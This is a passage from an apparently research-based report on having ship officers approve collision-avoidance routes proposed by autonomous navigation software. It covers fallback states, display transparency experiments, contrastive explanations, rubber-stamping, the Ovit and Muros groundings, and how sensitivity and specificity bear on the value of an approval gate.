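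**Calling a second person** carries little risk, but it takes time. If the program calls the master at minute 4 and the master needs eight minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, it will be too late for the 30° turn, and just over a minute and a half will remain to decide on the 60° turn. To be useful, the call has to go out well before the first deadline, so it will sometimes wake the master unnecessarily. The fire chapter of IMO's Code has a model for this. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. The Code has no equivalent for an unanswered proposal to make an avoidance manoeuvre, though it expects the master to receive alerts at all times.

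### Fallback states

The remaining default is to enter a fallback state, which the MASS Code defines as a predefined state for when the ship cannot stay within her operational envelope. The envelope is the written description of what she can do and under what limits. Under paragraph 8.4 of IMO's Code:

- the conditions for entering and leaving a fallback state, and the actions involved, should be predefined and possible to test;
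- the ship's response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment while she returns to normal operation;
- a risk assessment should show that the state prevents matters from getting worse and does not itself create an intolerable risk;
- more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time if the risk assessment calls for it;
- the ship should be able to notify the crew and remote operators when she is entering a fallback state and while she is in one.

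If the ship goes beyond even her fallback states, paragraph 8.5 calls for contingency plans. Rødseth and Wennersberg prefer the word "fallback" to "minimum risk condition" because the Code requires only a state without intolerable risk, not the safest possible one.

Paragraph 8.4 applies when the ship leaves her envelope, so an unanswered proposal doesn't automatically trigger it. If the envelope has no condition about an approver, the ship may still be inside it while heading for a collision. But under the Code, the envelope should cover the division of tasks between people and systems, so the designer can include a condition that somebody answers each proposal within a stated time. Missing that deadline then takes the ship outside her envelope and into a fallback state that the flag administration has already examined.

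The choice of fallback state depends on where the ship is and how late the fallback begins. Rødseth's paper in Lee and Rødseth gives dropping anchor and shutting down propulsion as examples of last resorts, but an anchor is no use in deep ocean. In the crossing encounter, stopping works well if it begins at minute 7.3. If it begins at minute 18, own ship is still moving slowly towards the other ship's track when the other ship arrives, and they pass about 300 metres apart, compared with 650 metres if own ship had held course. Each fallback state therefore has a latest start time, and the program has to trigger it before then.

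For the crossing encounter, a designer could combine the defaults. The proposal appears at minute 2, and the program calls the master if nobody has acknowledged it by minute 4. If nobody has acknowledged it by minute 7.3, the ship begins to slow. If an officer has acknowledged the proposal but not decided, the program replaces the 30° turn with the 60° turn and counts down to minute 13.6. By that point, slowing to half speed would give a CPA of only 0.4 miles, so if the officer still hasn't acted, the ship has to stop or make the larger turn. Stopping gives a CPA of about 1.1 miles and keeps the ship on the track the master approved, while turning gives about 1.4 miles but takes the ship through water that only the program has checked.

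## What to show the person who must decide

An officer can press "reject" at any time, but needs a reason to do so. At minute 2 of the crossing encounter, the program proposes that the ship turn 30° to starboard at minute 5. The table shows what a screen could display when the program makes this proposal, and how each item could lead the officer to reject it.

| What to show | In the crossing encounter | Possible reason to reject |
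|---|---|---|
| Ships detected, and by which sensors | One ship, bearing 047°, 8.1 miles away, on radar and AIS | The officer can see a fishing boat that isn't listed |
| Type of encounter | Crossing; own ship gives way under Rule 15 | The officer thinks a different rule applies |
| Predicted movements | The other ship holds 270° at 15 knots; own ship passes 1.5 miles off at minute 21 | Ships often alter course here for a nearby port |
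| Alternatives | 15° to starboard: 0.6 miles; 60° to starboard: 3.2 miles | The officer prefers the wider pass |
| Reason for the choice | The smallest turn tested that keeps the ships a mile apart | A mile is too close in this weather |

The first three rows show what the program has detected and what it expects to happen. Jose and colleagues, following the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, call this kind of information transparency. They distinguish it from explanation, which the last two rows provide by showing why the program prefers one manoeuvre to another.

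Transparency and explanation help with different errors. If the radar has missed a fishing boat, no explanation of the turn will mention it. The officer can notice that the boat is missing only by comparing the list of detected ships with the view outside. An explanation is more useful when the manoeuvre is easy to see but looks wrong. If the program proposes a turn to port across the other ship's bow, it could explain that it found no breach of Rule 15 because the ships stay more than 2 miles apart. The officer then knows that the program has detected the other ship, and that the disagreement is about a distance somebody chose when setting up the program.

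### Experiments on transparency

The most developed work on what to display comes from Koen van de Merwe of DNV and the University of South-Eastern Norway. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) divide the information into layers covering what the system perceives, how it reasons, what it decides and what it plans to do. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that he observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know, and developed the screens in workshops with five.

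Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues then tested the layers on 34 navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024). The navigators interpreted the output of a collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The researchers used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the screen showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

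More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic made nearly everything worse, but navigators with more transparency still understood the system's reasoning well. However, they took longer to comprehend the decisions and planned actions when the screen also showed the reasoning. At a gate, this leaves less time for the rest of the review. An officer who has 5.3 minutes and spends one of them reading has 4.3 left to look out the window and check the chart and compass. The designer should therefore time officers using the finished screen before setting the deadline.

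Situation awareness can help a navigator catch errors, because one who understands a proposal is better placed to reject it. But the experiment doesn't show how many bad manoeuvres the navigators would have stopped.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, reported more mixed results. They built layers from labels, diagrams and simulations, and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured situation awareness with a standard technique, pausing the simulation to ask participants about the traffic. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A screen that already predicts the outcome may leave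 the officer with little to do except watch, which is a serious drawback when the officer must decide whether to approve a route.

There is still a good case for showing predictions, because the ability to project future states seems to be the first thing people lose. In a simulated coastal voyage in the Baltic, Maier, Silva-Löbling and colleagues found that automated navigation and high workload each reduced the helmsman's situation awareness, and that this ability suffered most. Madsen's slides, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (2024), describe the system's projection as the most important layer.

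A projection can also look more certain than it is. The screen could allow for a 10° turn by the other ship in either direction and show a CPA of "0.9 to 2.1 miles", which would tell the officer more than a single line ending at 1.5. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar display, which uses progress bars or coloured areas on the chart to show how well a manoeuvre would withstand errors in the data.

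*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant control. Transparency helped operators when the automation ran individual components, but the benefit did not reappear when it took over whole procedures. A collision avoidance system plans a whole manoeuvre, so it is probably closer to the second case, which suggests some caution about expecting the same benefit on ships.

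### How a contrastive explanation works

A navigator who doubts a proposed turn is likely to ask why the program chose it over some other manoeuvre. A contrastive explanation answers that question by comparing the two. Jose and colleagues generate one from the cost function, the formula that scores each candidate manoeuvre, in four steps:

1. The program takes its proposal and something to compare it with. One comparison is always with the original route. The other is with an alternative of a kind that navigators would recognise, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed. From all the candidates of that kind, the program picks the one with the lowest total cost.
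2. It compares the costs term by term and keeps only the terms on which the proposal does better.
3. From those, it selects the term with the largest difference.
4. It converts that term into something a navigator can use and inserts it into a ready-made sentence. The collision cost becomes a CPA, for example, and the COLREGs cost becomes a rule number.

The invented penalties from "How the program produces a route proposal, and how it goes wrong" illustrate this for a proposed 30° turn to starboard at minute 0. Compared with holding course, the proposal has a lower penalty only for collision risk (0.5 against 16.5), so the explanation is that the ships pass 1.95 miles apart instead of 0.35. Compared with a 30° turn to port, it has a lower penalty only for turning to port (0 against 20), so the explanation is the rule behind that penalty. Compared with a 60° turn to starboard, it has a lower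 penalty only for the size of the turn (3 against 6), so the explanation is that own ship turns 30° instead of 60°.

Each of these statements is true and short enough to read in a few seconds. But step 2 discards every term on which the alternative does better. An officer comparing the two starboard turns learns that the proposed turn is smaller, but not that turning another 30° would more than double the passing distance. The officer might well prefer the larger turn for that reason.

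The method also produces reasons for bad proposals. The program proposes the candidate with the lowest total cost, so any alternative with a higher total must be worse on at least one term. The program can give that term as a reason even if the weights are badly chosen or the radar has missed a ship. A designer could reduce this bias toward the proposal by displaying its largest disadvantage next to its largest advantage, as in "half the turn, but passes 1.95 miles off instead of 4.11". The program has already calculated both figures.

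### Four officers and four trials

Jose and colleagues tried their explanations on four experienced officers, who all held or had held management-level certificates. Each watched four videos of encounters on a ferry route in calm weather. The screen showed the proposed manoeuvre, the original route and one alternative, and the officers could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the proposal. The ship in the videos was modelled on an 8-metre boat that manoeuvres easily, and there was no shallow water.

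| Trial | Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | One other ship, either head-on or crossing | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| 3 | Two ships head-on | 1 of 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Two ships crossing; own ship gives way to one and stands on for the other | 3 of 4 | 1 |

In Trial 3, the encounter mentioned earlier, three officers declined because they wanted to talk to the other ships. The officer who accepted said that the comparison with an alternative had helped. Officers who saw the same screen thus made opposite decisions, and most of those who declined wanted an option the program didn't have.

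The officers also rated the explanations from 0 to 10. They found the explanations useful and liked having an alternative for comparison, but they were less sure that the screen gave them enough information to decide, and they tended to think the explanations slowed them down. Some of the doubt may have arisen because the screen lacked the radar plotting tools and full electronic chart they normally use. The researchers warn that some of the enthusiasm may have been due to novelty.

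The study can't show whether explanations help officers catch errors, because its trials had no agreed right answers and all of them included explanations. Counting acceptances wouldn't show this even with a larger group, because a good screen should lead officers to accept good proposals and reject bad ones.

### One route, two routes or the whole set

Jose's screen shows one proposal for approval and one alternative for comparison. The Japanese manoeuvring assistant described earlier offers up to two routes to choose from. At the other extreme, *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that displays every course and speed available to the ship and marks those that lead to a conflict.

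One display is a graph with change of heading on one axis and change of speed on the other, so each point represents a manoeuvre. The program colours red the points that would bring the ships too close together and marks its proposed manoeuvre with an asterisk. An operator who disagrees with the proposal can pick any other point outside the red area, and an alarm sounds if the chosen point is inside it.

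In the crossing encounter, with a limit of 1 mile and an instant manoeuvre at minute 5, the three formats would give the officer the following:

| Format | What the officer sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 30° to starboard, CPA 1.5 miles | Whether something better was available |
| Two routes | Also 60° to starboard, CPA 3.2 miles | Turns in between, and changes of speed |
| Whole set | At 15 knots, courses from about 350° to 022° are red; on 000°, speeds from about 10 to 18 knots are red | Why the program chose 030°, and which safe courses break the COLREGs |

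The map shows how much room there is for error. The proposed course of 030° is 8° clear of the red area, so a slightly smaller turn would still work. The map also shows that slowing below 10 knots would be enough without a turn. An officer who rejects the proposal can use the map to find an alternative, whereas one who has seen only a single route has to start again with less time left.

But "not red" means only that the ships will not come too close. In one of Huang's simulations, own ship had to give way to a ship crossing from starboard, and the program put its asterisk on a turn to port because Huang and colleagues had deliberately left the COLREGs out of the automatic mode and left the operator to apply them. The operator then entered a turn to starboard, and the program kept to it. In the crossing encounter, 30° to port is also free of red, with a CPA of 2.2 miles. The map also can't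 colour a course red for leading towards an undetected boat, and a large white area may make the officer more confident than the data justify.

Huang and colleagues tested the calculations in simulation but did not study how people read the map. Their program carries out its own choice if nobody intervenes, so a designer would have to change that behaviour before using the map at an approval gate. Neither they nor Jose and colleagues compared the three formats on the same officers, so choosing between the formats is a matter of judgement.

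For an open-sea turn with about five minutes for review, a sensible starting point is to show one proposal and one alternative, with the map one key press away. The two should differ enough to make comparison useful. Starboard turns of 30° and 35° give the officer almost nothing to compare, and both depend on the same list of ships. Three of Jose's four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one suggested that the system offer an initial alternative and let the officer replace it. Officers also asked for alternatives with different CPA and TCPA values. One thought speed reductions were unnecessary because ships rarely slow down to avoid others. That is a reason to rank them below turns, but they should still be included because a shoal may rule out the turns.

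### Explanations on demand

In Jose and colleagues' trial 1, one officer paid little attention to the explanation because the track on the map was clear enough. Another officer thought explanations could speed up decisions in encounters with several ships. The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues suggest providing them on request.

That saves time in simple encounters, but it relies on the officer to ask, and an officer who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to. The display should therefore always show the information that could reveal an error, including the detected ships, the sensors that detected them, the type of encounter and the predicted tracks. The comparison with alternative routes can appear when the officer presses a key.

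The program should automatically show its explanation for some proposals, such as a turn to port for a crossing ship, a proposal that meets only a lowered CPA limit, or one that depends on a ship that only one sensor has detected. Officers seldom see such a message, so they are more likely to notice it than a paragraph that accompanies every turn.

Zhang and colleagues propose adjusting the amount, timing and form of explanation to the danger and the operator's condition. The system would estimate that condition from signs such as slow responses and workload. This might help a tired officer, but it would make the screen less predictable, and a wrong estimate could hide information when the officer needs it.

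### What seafarers valued and feared

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people connected with the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 who opened the survey, 66 finished it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of two encounters, one simple and one with dense traffic, and described what they would do. They then saw the images again with an assistant's decision and the importance it gave to speed and rudder.

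The respondents mostly found the assistant's output easy to understand but trusted it only moderately. On a five-point scale, their typical answer was 2 to statements that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable and 3 to positive statements about it. Their trust hardly differed between the simple and the dense encounter. Few said that the assistant had changed what they intended to do, which isn't surprising, since its decisions were always correct and most respondents had already made sound decisions themselves.

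Their written comments are more useful to a designer. Respondents valued help in building a picture of the traffic, reassurance for young officers, and more time for factors the assistant didn't cover. They worried about faulty sensors and false satellite positions, traffic in which one encounter leads to another, and more distraction and alarms on the bridge. Many of these concerns are about whether the inputs are sound. A line stating that the radar and AIS positions agree to within 50 metres would address that, unlike a list of importance scores for speed and rudder.

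Respondents also feared that officers would stop thinking for themselves, especially junior officers who had never learned to judge traffic without help. The reassurance that some respondents valued for young officers could have this effect. The 66 respondents were self-selected, saw still images and were given no wrong advice, so the survey records opinions about an assistant, not how people behave when it makes a mistake.

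### When an explanation persuades too well

Much of the research on transparency aims to make people more willing to rely on automation. For example, *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, by Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, starts from the need to build users' trust and from people's reluctance to rely on systems they don't fully understand. When an officer must approve or reject a proposed route, more trust helps only if the officer still rejects the bad proposals.

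The usual measures, such as overall accuracy, can improve even when explanations lead the officer to approve more bad proposals. Suppose a program makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad. Without explanations, the officer stops 10 of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 98 good ones. With persuasive explanations, the officer stops only 5 bad ones but wrongly rejects just 20 good ones. The officer's overall accuracy rises from 89.2% to 96.5%, but the ship carries out 15 bad manoeuvres instead of 10. These figures are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever most proposals are good.

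In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave participants a simplified collision avoidance task with an imperfect aid, and told some of them beforehand which features of the situation the aid used. Those participants followed its advice more often and performed better. This benefit came from the instructions, so it took up no space on the screen. But the result is hard to interpret, because following a mostly correct aid more often improves average performance even if people also follow its wrong advice more often.

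Showing a confidence score may not lead to safer decisions, even though it could tell people when to doubt the advice. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) paired some of an aid's recommendations with a score that reflected the difficulty of the trial. The scores did not make people follow the aid more overall or make their manoeuvres safer. A score would also help little when the program has missed a boat, because the program can still be highly confident about the ships it has detected.

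*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* provides evidence on the other side. Participants directed unmanned vehicles with the help of a program that recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. In every block of eight missions, its advice was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the program more. Accepting every recommendation would have been a poor strategy, so the improvement is more encouraging than one with a nearly perfect aid. But an officer who sees one bad proposal in 50 has much less reason to stay alert than these participants did.

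Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they increase trust, and that much of the field's design guidance lacks empirical support. Designers also can't rely on officers to report whether an explanation has helped, because in an experiment covered in "How well people catch bad routes", people's sense of understanding did not predict their accuracy.

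A designer can control the wording of the explanation. "Turn 30° to starboard: complies with Rule 15 and passes 1.5 miles clear" gives the officer two reasons to agree. The program could instead explain the same turn by listing three assumptions for the officer to check: "Turn 30° to starboard: assumes one ship, holding 270°, and no small craft to starboard." This version takes no longer to read.

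## How well people catch bad routes

Sensitivity is the share of bad proposals that the approver stops, and specificity is the share of good proposals that the approver lets through. Neither rate means much without the other, because an officer who rejects everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, while an officer who approves everything has the reverse.

To measure how well officers catch bad routes, someone must first decide which proposed routes are bad. A ship's log can show which routes the officer approved, but not which of those were bad. The evidence therefore comes mostly from simulators and investigations of ships that ran aground.

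### Seven navigators and eight proposals

A Norwegian simulator experiment measured both rates for ship navigation. The researchers took eight difficult traffic situations from records of 1,010 ferry crossings in Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway that is three to four miles wide in the area they used. They rebuilt them in a full bridge simulator, with a manoeuvrable 80-metre container vessel as own ship. An experienced navigator chose a manoeuvre for each situation, and a mock-up program displayed it as if the program had generated it.

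The seven participants each went through all eight scenarios in random order. According to Madsen and colleagues, they were senior-year deck officer students with at least two years at sea, and they didn't know that the program was a mock-up. They stayed off the bridge until the program called them. There, an electronic chart showed the original route and the proposed one, and they could also use radar, a second chart and the view outside. One to two minutes after they arrived, the ship would begin the manoeuvre by itself unless they took over.

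Independent experts judged whether each proposal called for intervention, and the researchers' rule was to drop any scenario on which the experts disagreed. That makes the test more clear-cut than real traffic, where experienced officers often disagree about a turn. Four of the eight proposals needed intervention.

That gave 56 runs, half with a bad proposal and half with a good one. By coincidence, the participants missed exactly as many necessary interventions as they made needless ones, so sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy all came out the same. The results for individual participants and scenarios put a ceiling on that figure:

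- In scenario 5, five participants took over although the proposal was good.
- Participant 1 took over in seven of the eight scenarios, including all four with bad proposals, and so also stopped three of the four good ones. At least two of those three were outside scenario 5.
- That makes at least seven needless interventions in 28 runs with good proposals, and therefore at least seven missed or late ones in the 28 runs with bad proposals.

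Average sensitivity and specificity were therefore at most 75%. Participants also differed widely. Participant 1 had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 25%. Participant 4 took over only twice, and so stopped no more than half of the bad proposals.

Accuracy varied just as much between scenarios. In scenario 8, all seven participants correctly intervened. In scenario 5, only two of the seven made the right decision. Another ship in that scenario, a ferry, gave way to a larger cruise ship when she was supposed to hold her course under Rule 15, which an officer relying on the rules would not expect.

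Two of the five needless interventions in scenario 5 led to a close-quarters situation, in which ships come too near each other for safety, although the program's manoeuvre would have been fine. When the researchers interviewed them afterwards, the participants involved hadn't noticed the close pass and thought they had understood the traffic well enough.

### Feeling that you understand

Participants also rated, on a scale of 0 to 100, how easy it was to understand how the program had arrived at its suggestions. The average was 59, and ratings ranged from 21 to 78. The ratings showed no clear connection with accuracy, and participants who felt they understood less did not clearly intervene more often. With only seven participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate connection. When Madsen and colleagues asked whether any of the suggestions had been misleading, two participants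 said no, although half of the suggestions were sub-optimal.

Almost all participants misread one proposal. Two ships were approaching from starboard, and participants thought the proposed route turned to port to pass ahead of both. It actually went behind the first ship and then turned to port to pass further from the second. The route was still sub-optimal, so participants who rejected it because they misread it would have been scored as intervening correctly, and the measured sensitivity includes some of these rejections.

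### From a veto window to an approval gate

The experiment tested a veto window, since the ship went ahead unless the participant intervened. Several participants who intervened unnecessarily said they wanted to make the manoeuvre as soon as possible, and the quickest intervention came after 15 seconds. Some of them may have agreed with the program's manoeuvre and objected only to the wait. At an approval gate, they could have pressed "approve" to make the ship turn at once, and their judgement would have counted as correct. Specificity might therefore be higher at an approval gate.

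The effect on sensitivity is harder to guess. A gate prevents a distracted officer from letting a bad proposal through by doing nothing, but an officer who habitually presses "approve" can still let it through in a second.

The mixture of proposals matters more. Half of them were bad, which gave participants good reason to keep looking for problems, while an approver at sea might go weeks without seeing a bad one. The participants were also new to the program, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of use. Both differences suggest that sensitivity would be lower at sea and specificity higher.

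Other differences suggest that people would catch more bad routes at sea than in the study. The researchers chose difficult encounters, and participants did well in the simple ones, which make up much of a normal voyage. Participants had one to two minutes, compared with 5.3 minutes in the crossing encounter. The display showed them only a line on a chart, without reasons for the route. The flaws were also subtle, and according to Madsen and colleagues, none of the sub-optimal suggestions would have caused a collision. A route across a sandbank should be easier to catch, although the two groundings described below show that people miss those too.

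### Pilots who had to give consent

An aviation study tests approval more directly. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) examined cockpit automation that proposes an action to which a person must consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control.

Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction had incompatible goals. In others, the aircraft's automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. A pilot who noticed the conflict could refuse the action.

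The pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* often failed to notice actions they should have stopped, and so allowed them. They did worse under time pressure and were especially poor at detecting conflicts caused by how the automation carried out an instruction.

That last result matters for ships because an officer can agree with the purpose of a proposal and overlook a flaw in its details. In the crossing encounter, a turn to starboard to pass behind the other ship looks right. But if the proposal also includes a return to 000° at minute 8, an officer who judges it only by the starboard turn will approve the near-collision described earlier.

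The experiment is limited as evidence about ships because cockpits in 2001 had different displays, a descent happens faster than most encounters at sea, and every descent in the experiment contained a conflict. But the pilots were qualified, knew the aircraft type, and had the authority to refuse, which is what most designers would hope for in an approver.

In aviation, a veto window is called management by exception, meaning that a person steps in only when something goes wrong. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied it by presenting controllers, pilots and dispatchers with a possible future air traffic control system. None of these experiments had the same people approve some proposals and veto others, and the tasks are too different to compare across studies, so it isn't known whether people catch more errors with a gate or a veto window. A designer has a firmer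 basis for choosing between them in what happens when nobody answers.

### How approval turns into rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving proposals without a check that could have led to rejection. An approver can do it while looking at the screen and feeling responsible. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a program's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead people to do something wrong because the program recommended it, as when an officer approves a bad turn to port. It can also lead them to miss something necessary because the program didn't mention it, as when an officer doesn't look for a fishing boat because the screen lists only one ship.

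Long runs of good proposals encourage officers to approve routes without checking them carefully. If one proposal in 100 is bad, there is a 37% chance that the next 100 will all be good. At four proposals a day, that is 25 days in which an officer who pressed "approve" at a glance would get the same results as one who checked carefully, and have more time for other work.

According to *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), it is widely accepted that people supervise highly automated systems poorly because their minds drift from tasks that don't need constant interaction. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) reached a similar view in its July 2025 annual report. MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) describes the MAIB's view as being that under-stimulated people find other things to do and can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of trouble.

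One seafarer told researchers that "crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything", according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026). Another thought that automation needs monitoring by people who can step in when it fails. Together, these comments suggest that the ship needs a watchful person but its equipment gives that person less and less reason to watch. Unlike plain monitoring, an approval gate requires a response, but pressing a button takes very little attention.

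Familiarity can add to the trust, as early agreement with the program did in the Chalmers study. The software company Robosys ran simulator trials with the Australian Maritime College in which participants tried to tell courses set by people from those set by its program. The company's chief strategy officer, Nigel Lee, told MarineLink that the program's choices were in the middle of the range and that the exercise was building trust. But a program with a false satellite position can also produce a course that looks like a sensible officer's.

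An officer under time pressure will probably still read the proposal, which takes a few seconds and is enough to catch a turn in the wrong direction. But the officer will probably skip slower checks, such as taking compass bearings, which can reveal things the program doesn't know.

**Fading skill** takes longer to appear. An officer who approves turns no longer has to work them out, and after enough months may be slower to see that one is wrong. Respondents in the Antwerp survey feared something similar. This is plausible, but neither the Norwegian experiment nor the pilot study followed people over time, so they don't show how fast the skill fades. The loss would also be hard to notice aboard, because an officer who can no longer judge the proposals performs as well as one who can, as long as the proposals are good.

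The last cause is organisational. It is easier for a company to record that an officer pressed "approve" than whether they looked out of the window first, so an officer can appear to have done the duty without checking the route. The officer may also assume that the manufacturer tested the program thoroughly, while the manufacturer relies on the officer to catch what the tests missed. The section "Preventing rubber-stamping and testing for it" covers the remedies.

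### The grounding of the *Ovit*

People were approving routes without checking them before programs began proposing routes. On 18 September 2013, the chemical tanker *Ovit* ran aground on the Varne Bank, a well-charted sandbank in the Dover Strait, while carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Brindisi. She was following her planned route, which went straight over the bank.

According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), an inexperienced junior officer planned the route on the ship's ECDIS without supervision. The master did not check the plan before departure, and the chief officer did not check it when he took over the watch at 02:30. The ECDIS had a function for checking a finished route. According to the insurer Steamship Mutual, this function identified the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank, but nobody used it while planning the voyage.

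The chief officer then checked the ship's position only against the track on the ECDIS, which she was following. He had set the display to an unsuitable scale, and the system's audible alarm didn't work. A deck cadet on lookout saw flashing white lights ahead but didn't identify or report them. At 04:17 the ship passed close to the light float that marks the bank, and at 04:34 she grounded. The chief officer thought the engines had failed and took 19 minutes to realise the ship was aground.

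The tanker could have been stopped at one more point, the one most like a modern approval screen. At 04:11, 23 minutes before the grounding, an alarm sounded at Dover Coastguard because the tanker was heading into an alert zone around the bank. Its symbol on the operator's display turned red and began to flash. The operator, who was in the middle of a radio exchange with another vessel, opened a drop-down menu and selected an option that "authorised" the approach. This silenced the alarm and turned the symbol black again. The operator then went back to the radio, and nobody called the tanker.

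The operator was unqualified and unsupervised, and the Coastguard had never formalised the procedure for warning ships. The menu's design made this worse, because the quickest way to stop the noise was to record that the ship's approach was acceptable. An approval gate can have the same flaw if the alarm for a new proposal keeps sounding until the officer presses "approve". The separate "acknowledge" button suggested earlier avoids this flaw.

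### The grounding of the *Muros*

According to a paper for the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), the master of the bulk carrier *Muros* was handing over the watch to the second officer around midnight on 2 December 2016 when he told her to amend the passage plan to take the ship through a different traffic separation scheme. She redrew the route on the ECDIS while in charge of the watch. At 02:48, the ship ran aground on Haisborough Sand, off the Norfolk coast. The ship stayed there for six days, and tugs then had to tow it to Rotterdam with a damaged rudder.

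According to MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Muros* (2017), the master ordered the change to the route but never saw or approved the result. The second officer checked her own route on the ECDIS, but at a scale too small to show that the track over the sand was unsafe. The system also automatically generated warnings of the dangers there, but she didn't change the route (MAIB, 2017). MAIB concluded that those on board had ignored, overlooked or disabled the system's safeguards.

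SWZ|Maritime's *ECDIS shortcuts contribute to grounding* (2019) reports that revising the plan also conflicted with keeping the watch. The second officer took no action when the ship later crossed the 10-metre safety contour into shallow water, and no alarm sounded because the alarms were disabled. She may have fallen asleep at times, according to YBW's *MAIB releases report on the grounding of bulk carrier Muros*.

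The master of the *Ovit* had the whole stay in port to look at the plan, so lack of time doesn't explain why he didn't. On the *Muros*, a small amendment was made at a busy moment without the approval that a new voyage plan would have needed. Requiring approval only for the original plan would not have prevented this. Software can require approval before it follows an amended track, but it can't make the approver check the route at the right scale. The second officer checked the route in good faith, but her check could not have led her to reject it.

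These groundings show that a ship can have a rule requiring route approval while nobody checks the route. They don't show how often a program would propose a similar route, because people drew both of these. They also don't show how often masters catch a bad plan, because a plan corrected in port doesn't produce an accident report. MAIB (2021) listed both groundings as similar accidents in its report on the cargo ship *Kaami*, and again devoted part of its analysis to the second check of a route.

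### Why most refusals are wrong

Even an attentive approver will refuse many more good proposals than bad ones, because good proposals are so much more common. Suppose a program makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are bad, and the approver refuses 80% of the bad ones (sensitivity) and accepts 90% of the good ones (specificity). The approver would then refuse 8 bad proposals and 99 good ones. The two percentages are invented, and are better than the participants achieved in the Norwegian experiment.

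| | Bad proposals | Good proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Approved | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The gate reduces the number of bad manoeuvres the ship carries out from ten to two. But only 8 of the 107 refusals, or about 7%, are right. With both rates at 75%, the upper limit in the Norwegian experiment, only about 3% of refusals would be right.

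For every refusal that prevents trouble, about 12 delay the ship for nothing, and somebody ashore may well ask the approver about those. The natural reaction is to refuse less often. Suppose the approver now stops only 4 of the 10 bad proposals but lets through 98% of the good ones. Of about 24 refusals, 17% are now right, so the approver's judgement seems to have improved, but the number of bad manoeuvres has tripled from two to six.

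Overall accuracy is as misleading here as it was for persuasive explanations, because an approver who never refuses a route is right 99% of the time, while the attentive approver in the table is right only 89.9%. A company that rewards its officers for agreeing with the program, or even for being right on average, therefore rewards them for approving routes without checking them.

### When needless refusals cost more than the gate saves

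The earlier rule for choosing a gate compared the harm it prevents with the average cost of asking. That cost has two parts: R, the cost of refusing a good proposal, and D, the cost of the delay and attention that every review takes. With q for the specificity, and p, s and W as before (the share of bad proposals, the sensitivity and the harm avoided by stopping a bad one), a gate is worth having if:

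p × s × W > (1 − p) × (1 − q) × R + D

Leave D aside for the moment. In the example, the gate saves 8W and costs 99R, so it pays only if a bad manoeuvre does more than about 12 times as much harm as a needless refusal. The break-even point depends heavily on how often the program is wrong:

| Bad proposals | Bad ones stopped per 1,000 | Good ones refused per 1,000 | W must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
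| 1 in 10 | 80 | 90 | 1.1 × R |
| 1 in 50 | 16 | 98 | 6 × R |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 99 | 12 × R |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 100 | 125 × R |

The approver is equally good in every row. As the program improves, the approver prevents less harm but causes almost the same amount of trouble. Adding D, the burden of each review, raises the break-even point further. If that burden is a tenth of the burden of a needless refusal, the break-even point for one bad proposal in 100 doubles to about 25.

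Most needless refusals probably do little harm. In the crossing encounter, refusing the 30° turn and making it by hand five minutes later reduces the passing distance by half a mile. But a refusal can lead to a worse manoeuvre, as it did twice in scenario 5. With the rates in the example, the gate does more harm than good if more than about 8% of needless refusals end as badly as a bad proposal would have.

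In scenario 5, two of the five needless interventions ended in a close-quarters situation. The encounter was unusually confusing, so this 40% rate may not be typical, and a close pass is less serious than a collision. Even so, two cases are enough that a designer needs to know what officers do after they refuse a route, as well as how often they refuse.

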